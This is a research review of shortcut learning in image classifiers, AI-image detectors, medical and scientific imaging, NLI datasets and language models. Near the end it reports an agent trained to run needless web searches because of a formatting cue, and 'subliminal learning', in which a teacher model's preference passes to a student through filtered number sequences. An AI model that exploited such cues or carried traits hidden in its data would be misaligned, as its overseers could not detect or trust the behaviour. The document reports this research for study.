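Camera settings also correlate naturally with what a photograph shows. About 40 million images in a version of LAION have Exif tags, which record these settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Exposure times also differ between photographs of birds and photographs of kitchens.

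They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, without altering any pixels. The first was a random sample, in which V between the topic and the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed was 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. These values cannot be compared with those for ImageNet, partly because the many rare combinations of settings inflate V.

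In CLIP-style models trained on the three sets, camera type interfered most with recognition when the correlation was strongest and tended to interfere least when it was weakest. The model trained on the weakest correlation also recognised objects best. Probe results were less clear. The researchers changed the correlation by choosing different images, so the content changed too, although the same topics were generally common in all three sets. Even so, this experiment is closer to normal training than the one with planted compression, because the photographs and their traces are real.

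### Why removing one trace weakens others

The planted correlation involved only compression, but the networks also retained more information about resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture. To remove compression traces, Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to a trained encoder. They alternated between training a classifier to identify the compression setting from the layer's output and adjusting the layer to make the classifier as uncertain as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Although this procedure used only compression labels, it also made encoders less sensitive to other traces.

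The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. "Augmentation" means random colour changes, greyscale and blur during training. The "effect" columns give the difference, in percentage points, between the arrangement where a shared trace helps and the one where it misleads.

| Treatment | Object accuracy | Effect of compression | Effect of resizing | Effect of camera type |
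|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Each treatment cost this network about a point of accuracy. The large pretrained encoders kept their accuracy or improved slightly with the added layer.

This result is probably compatible with the Whac-A-Mole result of Li and colleagues, in which reducing reliance on one cue increased errors from another, although Stojnić and colleagues say the two contradict each other. In UrbanCars, the scene and the extra object are in separate parts of the picture, and a network can learn to recognise one without the other. Compression, resizing and sharpening all change the same fine detail, so internal features that respond to one are likely to respond to the others, and blurring the picture weakens the traces of all three.

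A network also had more to gain from switching cues in UrbanCars, where each cue was right 95% of the time. The natural correlations in ImageNet are far weaker, and the added layer never trains on object labels, so its training does not favor strengthening a substitute. Stojnić and colleagues also did not measure reliance on backgrounds or watermarks, the most likely substitutes, after removing the traces.

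### How much harm do weak correlations do?

For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the average harm is probably small. The 2.7-point effect of compression in the table is the difference between two extremes, one where every image of the right class shares the test image's setting and one where every image of the wrong classes does. A correlation as weak as ImageNet's would rarely produce anything close to either. In the planted experiment, accuracy on the original images fell noticeably only when the correlation was much stronger than ImageNet's.

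But an average over all classes can be low even when a few classes are strongly linked to compression. Stojnić and colleagues also tried tying compression completely to some classes and not at all to the rest. This seemed to make networks more sensitive to compression than tying it to some of the images in every class. A dataset with a low V could therefore still contain a few classes that a network recognises partly by their compression. Nobody seems to have listed such classes for ImageNet.

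It is also uncertain how much of the sensitivity comes from correlations. The researchers trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. Compression had an effect of 2.0 points and resizing 6.1, about the same as with real photographs. They suggest that the generator had reproduced the traces in its training data, including their links to the subject. Alternatively, networks may retain some fine detail because it helps them recognise objects, which would make them sensitive to compression even without a correlation.

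Reducing the sensitivity often improved results on unusual images. With the extra augmentation, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. However, training on greyscale pictures could easily help with sketches for reasons unrelated to cameras. The added layer gives better evidence that reducing the sensitivity helps, because its training targeted only compression. It helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes made less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, slightly worse.

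### When real and fake images have different formats

The correlation can be almost perfect when each class has its own source, as with scanners in some medical collections. It is especially common in datasets used to train detectors of AI-generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six such datasets in which the photographs had mostly been through JPEG compression, while the generated images were saved as PNG, which loses no detail. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a more recent collection in which the real and generated images used different quantisation tables, so a program could separate them using the file header alone.

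Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with the output of eight generators. When they compressed the generated images, the detectors misclassified many more of them as photographs. This alone doesn't prove a shortcut, because compression might have destroyed traces left by the generators. The team therefore also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. One detector classified 80.5% of these as real, rising to 94.8% after light compression (quality 95) and 100% after heavy compression (quality 60). It had evidently learned to associate compression with real photographs.

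Image size was a second cue, because each generator produces images of a fixed size. A detector trained on 128-pixel images recognised most photographs as real but did worse on very small ones. Retraining ResNet-50 detectors on real and generated images matched for compression and size raised average accuracy across all eight generators from 71.7% to 82.7%, with less than a quarter of the training data. The same matching reduced accuracy by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, which produces images of the same size, so the earlier score had probably depended on size.

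Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) show in *BIAS-ID* that the same compression trace can count as evidence that an image is real or that it is fake. They trained three detectors on the same images, compressed differently for each detector, then measured how much compressing a test image changed the predicted probability that it was fake.

| Training data | Average change for real images | Average change for fake images |
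|---|---|---|
| Both kinds compressed at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only fake images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

If compression only made the task harder, real images would look more fake and fake images more real, as in the first row. In the other two rows, both kinds of image shift in the same direction, which indicates a bias.

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors for biases from compression, resizing, rotation and greyscale, and none was completely free of them. Accuracy can hide these biases. One detector, AIDE, became more accurate on one dataset as compression increased, even though its scores were shifting towards "real" for all images. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports a similar result on GenImage, where heavy compression seemed to improve a detector until the researchers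 matched the formats.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes matching formats by saving every image through the same JPEG procedure with identical quantisation tables. Any images that were already compressed will then have been compressed twice. Starting from uncompressed images avoids this, but file names don't always show whether an image has been compressed. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses the Synthbuster test collection because its images are supposed to be uncompressed. Ricker and colleagues excluded one generator's images from that collection because they were JPEGs saved as PNG files.

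Sensitivity to traces may also help detect generated images, since generators leave faint patterns. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained with a strong planted link between compression and class detected generated images better than a network trained on the original ImageNet, which averaged 57.3% where guessing would score 50%. They conclude that attention to fine detail helps with detection. However, their test follows earlier work by Ojha and colleagues, whose dataset is one of the six in which the photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are PNGs. A network that recognises compression well would have an advantage there even if it had learned nothing about generators.

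## What have shortcuts done in medical and scientific imaging?

Some shortcuts in medical images are objects that any doctor would recognise. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up clearly on later X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn that a network may learn to find the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then miss a collapsed lung in new emergency patients, who don't have a tube yet. Testing the network at another hospital might not expose the problem, because doctors there use tubes too.

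One disease can also serve as a cue for another. *RoentMod*, a study from 2026, used an image-editing model to add a single disease to chest X-rays that showed none. Existing diagnostic models then gave higher probabilities for other diseases too. *RoentMod* treats this as a sign of possible shortcuts, but some of the increase may be reasonable because fluid in the lungs and pneumonia can look alike on an X-ray.

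### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech and colleagues studied a less obvious cue, the hospital where the X-ray was taken. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new patients. The table gives each neural network's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

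| Training data | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | Both pooled | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 overstates the benefit of pooling. Within each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The gain comes from comparing patients across hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

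The pair-counting from the example of hospitals A and B roughly explains the rest. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to be ill than every NIH patient, and kept its usual accuracy within each hospital, would score about 0.93.

The pooled network scored higher in Indiana than either of the other networks, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the difference could be chance. Pooling therefore did not obviously make the network worse, but it inflated its test score. A hospital that adopted the network because of its score of 0.931 would probably get something closer to 0.8.

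To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
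| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the network did on new patients from the training hospitals. Only the network trained on balanced data did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The four trained on unbalanced data did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana scores are too imprecise to rank the five networks.

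The natural difference in rates had at least two causes. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The program that labelled these X-rays also counted one as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as possible, a looser standard than the one applied to the other two collections. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore learn how its X-rays were labelled as well as the hospital's disease rate.

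### Tokens, wards and inverted colours

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Technicians place a metal token at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the network used it as one cue because hospitals use different tokens.

The network could identify where an X-ray came from without the token. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images may explain this, though they couldn't establish which of these mattered.

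Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so air looked white instead of black. Those images also carried distinctive text. The researchers didn't notice these visible differences until they went back and looked through the images by hand.

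### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. These teams had often taken the images of infected patients from one source and the rest from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts.

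They exposed the problem by testing the networks on patients from other hospitals, where performance fell. They also used programs that estimate how much each part of an image affects a network's output, and these highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. Together, the two tests are stronger evidence than either alone, because a fall in performance could have other causes, such as a different mix of patients, and a highlighted marker might have little effect on the overall score.

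DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a network that performs well at a new hospital may still be relying on a shortcut. If that hospital also marks the X-rays of its sickest patients differently, the shortcut will keep working there.

Subtler cues can come from the way images are processed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks designed to check an image collection for one cue at a time. If such a network can separate the infected patients from the others, that cue is correlated with the label. The study found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither cue in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain cues that nobody checked for.

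A systematic review one year into the pandemic found few, if any, COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Reading race from an X-ray

Networks can also use patterns that, unlike markers and inverted colours, nobody has managed to see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' recorded race from chest X-rays and other scans, although radiologists can't. Networks could still make these predictions when the images were heavily filtered, so the information is probably not confined to one band of spatial frequencies.

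A network trained to diagnose disease could use race as a shortcut, and doctors checking its work would have no way to notice. If one group in the training data had a higher rate of a disease, or if doctors had missed the disease more often in that group, the network could apply that pattern to new patients.

Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, reply that a network can encode race without using it for diagnosis. For example, suppose the last inner layer of a network produces two numbers, one that varies with how cloudy the lungs are and one that varies with the patient's race. If the diagnosis is 1 × cloudiness + 0 × race, a linear probe on that layer can predict race perfectly, even though race has no effect on the diagnosis. If the weight on race were 0.5 instead, race would affect the diagnosis but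 the probe would be just as accurate, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses race.

 

Real networks can behave like the first case. The chest X-ray models of Compton and colleagues, for example, did not always use what they had encoded about the hospital. The reply still leaves open whether diagnostic networks use race, so researchers have to measure its effect on the diagnoses themselves.

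It is also unclear what the networks pick up. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well. Further tests suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between groups of patients. Heart ultrasound and chest X-rays show different things, so this doesn't settle the question for X-rays.

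A cue that doctors can't see may also reflect something real about the patient. Glocker and colleagues point to networks that predict age, smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina.

### Beans and knees

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans, and that it succeeded with moderate accuracy. They did the same for drinking beer. These are useful test cases because nobody expects a knee X-ray to show what a patient eats or drinks.

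The network probably predicts diet from signs of the clinic, the X-ray machine and the date. Eating habits vary by region, and different clinics serve different patients. Each clinic's machines leave their own traces in the images, and clinics replace their machines over time. A network that recognises the clinic from these traces can predict diet somewhat better than chance, just as ranking patients by hospital predicted pneumonia.

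Moderate accuracy is about what one would expect from such an indirect route, and researchers might be satisfied to report it for a real disease. If the label had been early arthritis instead of beans, the same result could have been mistaken for a discovery, because arthritis has a plausible connection to the knee.

### Two scanners of the same model

Hospitals could try to avoid such traces by all buying the same machine. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough. A photoacoustic scanner sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The images can show how much oxygen the blood carries.

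The researchers examined four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own traces in the images. The scanners differed in laser energy and sensor noise. One also produced faint rings, and its several broken sensors left streaks. The researchers then studied calf images of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs. These images came from two of the scanners, both at the same German hospital.

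Before training any networks, they tried to clean the images:

1. Realign the signals of sensors that responded too early.
2. Remove as much of the ring-shaped noise as possible without weakening the signal from the tissue.
3. Average eight consecutive frames.
4. Replace the signals of broken sensors with estimates from their neighbours.
5. Shift each image so that the skin is always at the same depth.

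This cleaning removed much of the visible difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the statistical dependence between image and scanner fell from 0.440 to 0.189, but it was still higher than the dependence between image and disease, which stayed at about 0.04.

A network could still tell the two scanners apart perfectly from the tissue alone, with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached an AUC of 0.98 using six wavelengths of light and 0.74 using one.

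To test whether this affects diagnosis, Bender and colleagues created correlations between scanner and disease by choosing whom to include. Each training set had 96 people, half of them ill and half from each scanner. They measured the correlation with φ, a signed version of Cramér's V for two yes-or-no categories. At a strength of 0.5, one scanner supplied 36 of the 48 patients and the other supplied 12.

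For the network trained on that set, the share of healthy people correctly identified differed by 50 percentage points between the scanners, and the share of patients detected differed by 31. When the training data had no correlation, the differences were 7 and 13 points, which could be chance. The network classified people entirely by scanner when the correlation was perfect.

The bias was already evident at a strength of 0.25, where 30 patients came from one scanner and 18 from the other. A small study could easily end up with such a split by accident. The scanner was also far easier to identify than the disease, which even the better networks detected with an AUC of only about 0.77.

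Programs that highlight influential parts of an image consistently showed that, without a correlation, the networks relied mostly on the middle of the tissue. As the correlation grew stronger, they relied more on noisy areas, including some above the skin, where there are no arteries.

The experiment is also relevant to the argument about race. In the networks trained without a correlation, the early and middle layers still contained plenty of information about the scanner, although the diagnoses showed no clear bias.

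These results show a risk for future studies more than an actual failure, because scanner and disease were almost unrelated in the full collection (φ of about 0.05). The two scanners were also different versions of the same model, and identical scanners might have been harder to tell apart.

### Noise in a diffraction pattern

A similar problem has appeared in materials science. A crystal's layers of atoms scatter X-rays at particular angles, producing bright features called Bragg reflections that reveal the material's structure. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes an experiment in which Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy.

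Both networks first learned from ordinary photographs in ImageNet. One then also learned from simulated diffraction patterns. Finally, the researchers trained both on the same 250 real patterns, and both achieved high accuracy in conventional tests.

Robustness tests and maps of the networks' attention showed that the network whose training included simulations relied on the Bragg reflections, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise. Simulations compute the reflections from known physics and need not reproduce the quirks of a real detector, which may be why they helped the network learn the right features.

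It is less clear why the noise predicted the composition. The researchers may have measured different compositions in different sessions or with different exposures. With only 250 patterns, chance could also have contributed. The comparison involves only two networks, so it is better evidence that high accuracy can hide a shortcut than that simulations reliably prevent one.

### What makes these fields prone to shortcuts

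Medical and scientific data usually come from a few sources. A collection of web photographs includes images from thousands of cameras, so the trace left by any one camera is a weak predictor of the label. In a study with two hospitals or two scanners, a single trace can split the whole dataset by source.

The halves then tend to differ in disease, because hospitals serve different people. The choice of equipment also depends on severity, since the sickest patients get the portable machine. Even with one machine, the timing of scans can create a shortcut. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out and software changes, so scanning all the patients before the healthy volunteers could be enough to create one.

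Laboratories vary in much the same way. Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) describes how four US laboratories tested the same catalyst and got results that differed with their equipment and procedures. If each laboratory specialised in different materials, a model trained on their pooled results could learn to recognise the laboratory, though the study did not look for shortcuts.

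Shortcuts are a bigger problem when the dataset is small or the diagnosis is difficult. Zech and colleagues add that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to suit networks designed for photographs. This can erase subtle signs of disease while leaving plenty of evidence of which hospital the X-ray came from.

### Why experts don't catch the faint cues

Radiologists learn to look for disease and disregard the rest of the image, where many of these cues are. They also usually see images from their own hospital, so they have little chance to notice how those images differ from other hospitals' images. The inverted colours at Mount Sinai show that a cue can escape notice even when it affects every pixel.

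Looking harder at an image doesn't help experts much with faint cues, because the cues aren't confined to a single spot. Patterns that identify the hospital cover most of an X-ray, and those that identify the scanner are still present in a patch of tissue 3 millimetres wide. Cleaning an image can mislead people, because it removes the differences they can see but leaves enough of the others for a network to use.

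Maps of the parts of an image that influence a network's prediction expose some shortcuts, such as text markers. But they show where the network finds its evidence, not what the evidence is. If a scanner's trace covers the whole knee, a map may highlight the joint only because the trace is there too. Researchers also made such maps for the network that predicted who avoids refried beans, and an expert who saw one without knowing what the network was predicting might have found it convincing.

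## Do shortcuts arise in text and in language models?

A text classifier works from the same words a person reads, so a cue in text is rarely invisible in the way a scanner's trace in an image can be. People can still miss it, because each sentence looks ordinary and the correlation with the label appears only over thousands of examples. The best-known cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

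Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. If the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, "there are animals outdoors" is an entailment, while "the dogs are chasing a stick" is neutral.

### Labels that half of the input gives away

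Researchers built SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 examples, by showing paid online workers the caption of a photograph and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers repeated certain patterns. They often wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They tended to write neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or a purpose. They wrote contradictions by using negation, or by mentioning a cat because so many captions described dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns, since their sample answers included "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose.

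Such habits leave annotation artefacts, which are patterns that come from how people wrote or labelled the data. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only counts of words and neighbouring word pairs in the hypotheses. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied sources, the figures were about 53% and 35%. The classifier never received the premises, so it could not have been judging whether the hypotheses followed from them.

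Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, but writers' habits can't be the only cause. In one dataset, a program had generated the sentence pairs from older annotations, and the hypothesis-only model still scored 86.6%, more than the best published result for a model that used both sentences (80.6%).

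A person reading the examples one at a time would not notice these cues. None of the five words most associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. One of them is "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity in a caption. A sentence about someone sleeping would not look suspicious to a reader. Length is also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. People found these patterns by counting, and methods such as *UNMASK* now search for cues in text classifiers automatically.

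A model that sees the full input may not use every cue in the data. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether the half-input classifier had labelled each example correctly. One of the best models of the time, which used both sentences, scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model relied on artefacts, though the remaining examples may also be harder for other reasons. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes a test in which researchers removed the premise only after training. The accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, fell to 35.5%, about the same as always giving one label. BERT had never trained on examples without a premise, so the unfamiliar input alone may explain the drop. The result is therefore weak evidence that BERT ignored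 the artefacts.

### Word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied a shortcut that uses both sentences, which is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the shortcut gives the same answer, but it is wrong.

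In MultiNLI's training data, this rule was right in 2,158 of the 2,419 cases where it applied, or 89%. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle them by learning that cue instead of grammar.

To test for the rule, McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the words always overlap but only half of the pairs are entailments. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on the entailments. They mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. When the subject and object had simply swapped places, BERT got every pair wrong. Online workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both halves.

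BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, since other tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, made BERT do very well on HANS, while its accuracy on MultiNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. But the extra examples could create new shortcuts. When McCoy and colleagues left out passive sentences that were entailments and kept passive sentences that were not, BERT scored 0% on the kind they had left out, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

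### Is every telltale word spurious?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in tasks that require understanding, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In a film review, for example, the word "amazing" usually signals praise, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. The paper defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature, on its own, changes the probabilities of the labels. With two equally common labels, P(label | word) would be 0.5 for every word. The XOR rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem has this property.

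Real datasets fail to meet this standard if the people who make them have even a slight bias. Suppose half of all possible sentences with "amazing" are negative, but a writer who thinks of a negative one discards it with probability r and starts again. Among the sentences with "amazing" that the writer keeps, the share that are positive is then 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the share is two-thirds, and more data from the same source would not change it, as with the two hospitals.

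Gardner and colleagues turned this into a statistical test and applied it to about 28,000 words in SNLI, which has three labels. With their strict correction for testing so many words, a word that appears 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to stand out from chance, which is one-third. A word that appears 10,000 times needs only about 36%. Many ordinary words passed the test, including "for", "to" and "there". When Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model one word at a time, the words most strongly tied to a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly tied words did. Readers can see all of these words, but nobody could notice by reading that a word appears with one label 36% of the time instead of 33%.

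One objection is that a word can predict the label because of what it means. "Amazing" is a word of praise, so someone who saw only that word would be right to guess that the review was positive. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for sorting reviews, and call it spurious only if the goal is to test understanding. Gururangan and colleagues similarly note that discarding every inference example with "animal" might keep a model from learning that a dog is an animal. The argument is therefore best read as a standard for designing tests. It is convincing for natural language inference, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, but much less so for sorting ordinary reviews.

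### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models learn from far more varied text than SNLI, but they still respond to superficial cues. It is harder to show that particular correlations in their training data cause this.

Language models can still answer many multiple-choice questions when they see only part of the input. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options from multiple-choice exams without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four options. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used a crude cue. For example, one model had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and it chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong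 in a kitchen.

More often, the models seemed to infer the missing question. When a model's written reasoning included a guess at the missing ARC question, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time if the model's answer was right and 9% of the time if the answer was wrong. Some of these questions may have been in the training data, and written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer. Even so, answering correctly from half of the input is weaker evidence of a shortcut for these models than it was for a program that counted words.

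*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studied sentence patterns, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, each with its own pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another area. Replacing key words with their opposites lowered the 94% only to 93%. This is good evidence that a link between pattern and subject, deliberately built into the training data, can become a shortcut.

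Shaib and colleagues' results for models they had not trained are less convincing. When judging the sentiment of short texts, GPT-4o was 69% accurate on familiar patterns and 36% accurate on unfamiliar ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it had not, which would make some drop likely for any model. They call this result speculative because they could not confirm what GPT-4o had trained on. They tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

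Reasoning models can still rely on shortcuts. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait, let me think" pushed models towards a wrong answer, and that reasoning models were somewhat more susceptible to these cues than standard ones. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that spurious associations in training text led models, including larger ones, to make confident factual errors.

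Such cues can affect everyday advice. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answered "walk", even though the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could also get this right for a bad reason, by always answering "drive". So they wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the best answer, just as walking would make sense if you were only buying a gift card at the car wash.

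| Model | Follows the hidden requirement when it applies | Follows it when it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but nine of the ten models, including Claude, did worse than people when measured by the difference between the columns. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people. Stronger models have come out since. The test measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether the errors come from correlations in the training data or from some other weakness in reasoning.

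### Searching because of a formatting cue

Many language models now act as agents, which can use tools such as a web search before they answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted a cue to find out whether an agent would learn to choose a tool for the wrong reason:

1. Take 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 maths problems, which call for running Python code.
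2. Add an instruction to every factual question that tells the model to put its final answer between "answer" tags. Leave the maths problems as they are.
3. Train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a reward more likely. The model earns a reward only for a correct final answer.
4. Give the trained model new maths problems, each once with the instruction and once without, and compare how often it searches.

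The last step is a counterfactual test. The problem stays the same, so any consistent difference in searching must come from the instruction.

| Training | Search rate with the instruction | Search rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| No planted cue | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Instruction on every factual question | 23.4% | 1.7% |

A label that made the question look like an entry from a web index had a similar effect on these problems. On an easier set of maths problems, the label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. An agent can run a useless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so checking only final answers could miss these searches.

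The shortcut depended on how reliable the cue was. When 80% of the training questions with the formatting instruction were factual, the instruction still raised the search rate by 11.7 percentage points, but at 70% it had no effect. Placing code-like cues on the maths problems did not make the agent run much more Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because the agent improved at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths. The cue's meaning evidently mattered too, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points. The exact reliability threshold is uncertain because the study used one small model and a single run for each condition.

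Yang and colleagues then had another language model judge each tool call, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. Searching on the maths problems fell to zero with and without the instruction. The penalty discourages any search on a maths problem, so the drop doesn't show that the agent stopped associating the instruction with searching.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Sometimes a language model learns something from text in which a reader could find no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They gave one language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the animal, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what was left. When they asked the student about animals, it showed the same preference as the teacher.

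Their explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its liking for cats equals a, and its tendency to write large numbers equals 2a + b. Teaching it to like cats raises a to 0.3, which also raises the number tendency to 0.6. A student model that also starts with both weights at zero then learns only to match the number tendency of 0.6. Gradient descent changes a twice as fast as b, because a has twice the effect on the number tendency, and it stops at a = 0.24 and b = 0.12. The student has acquired most of the first model's liking for cats without any example about cats. In a student whose number tendency is −2a + b instead, the same training would end at a = −0.24, a dislike of cats.

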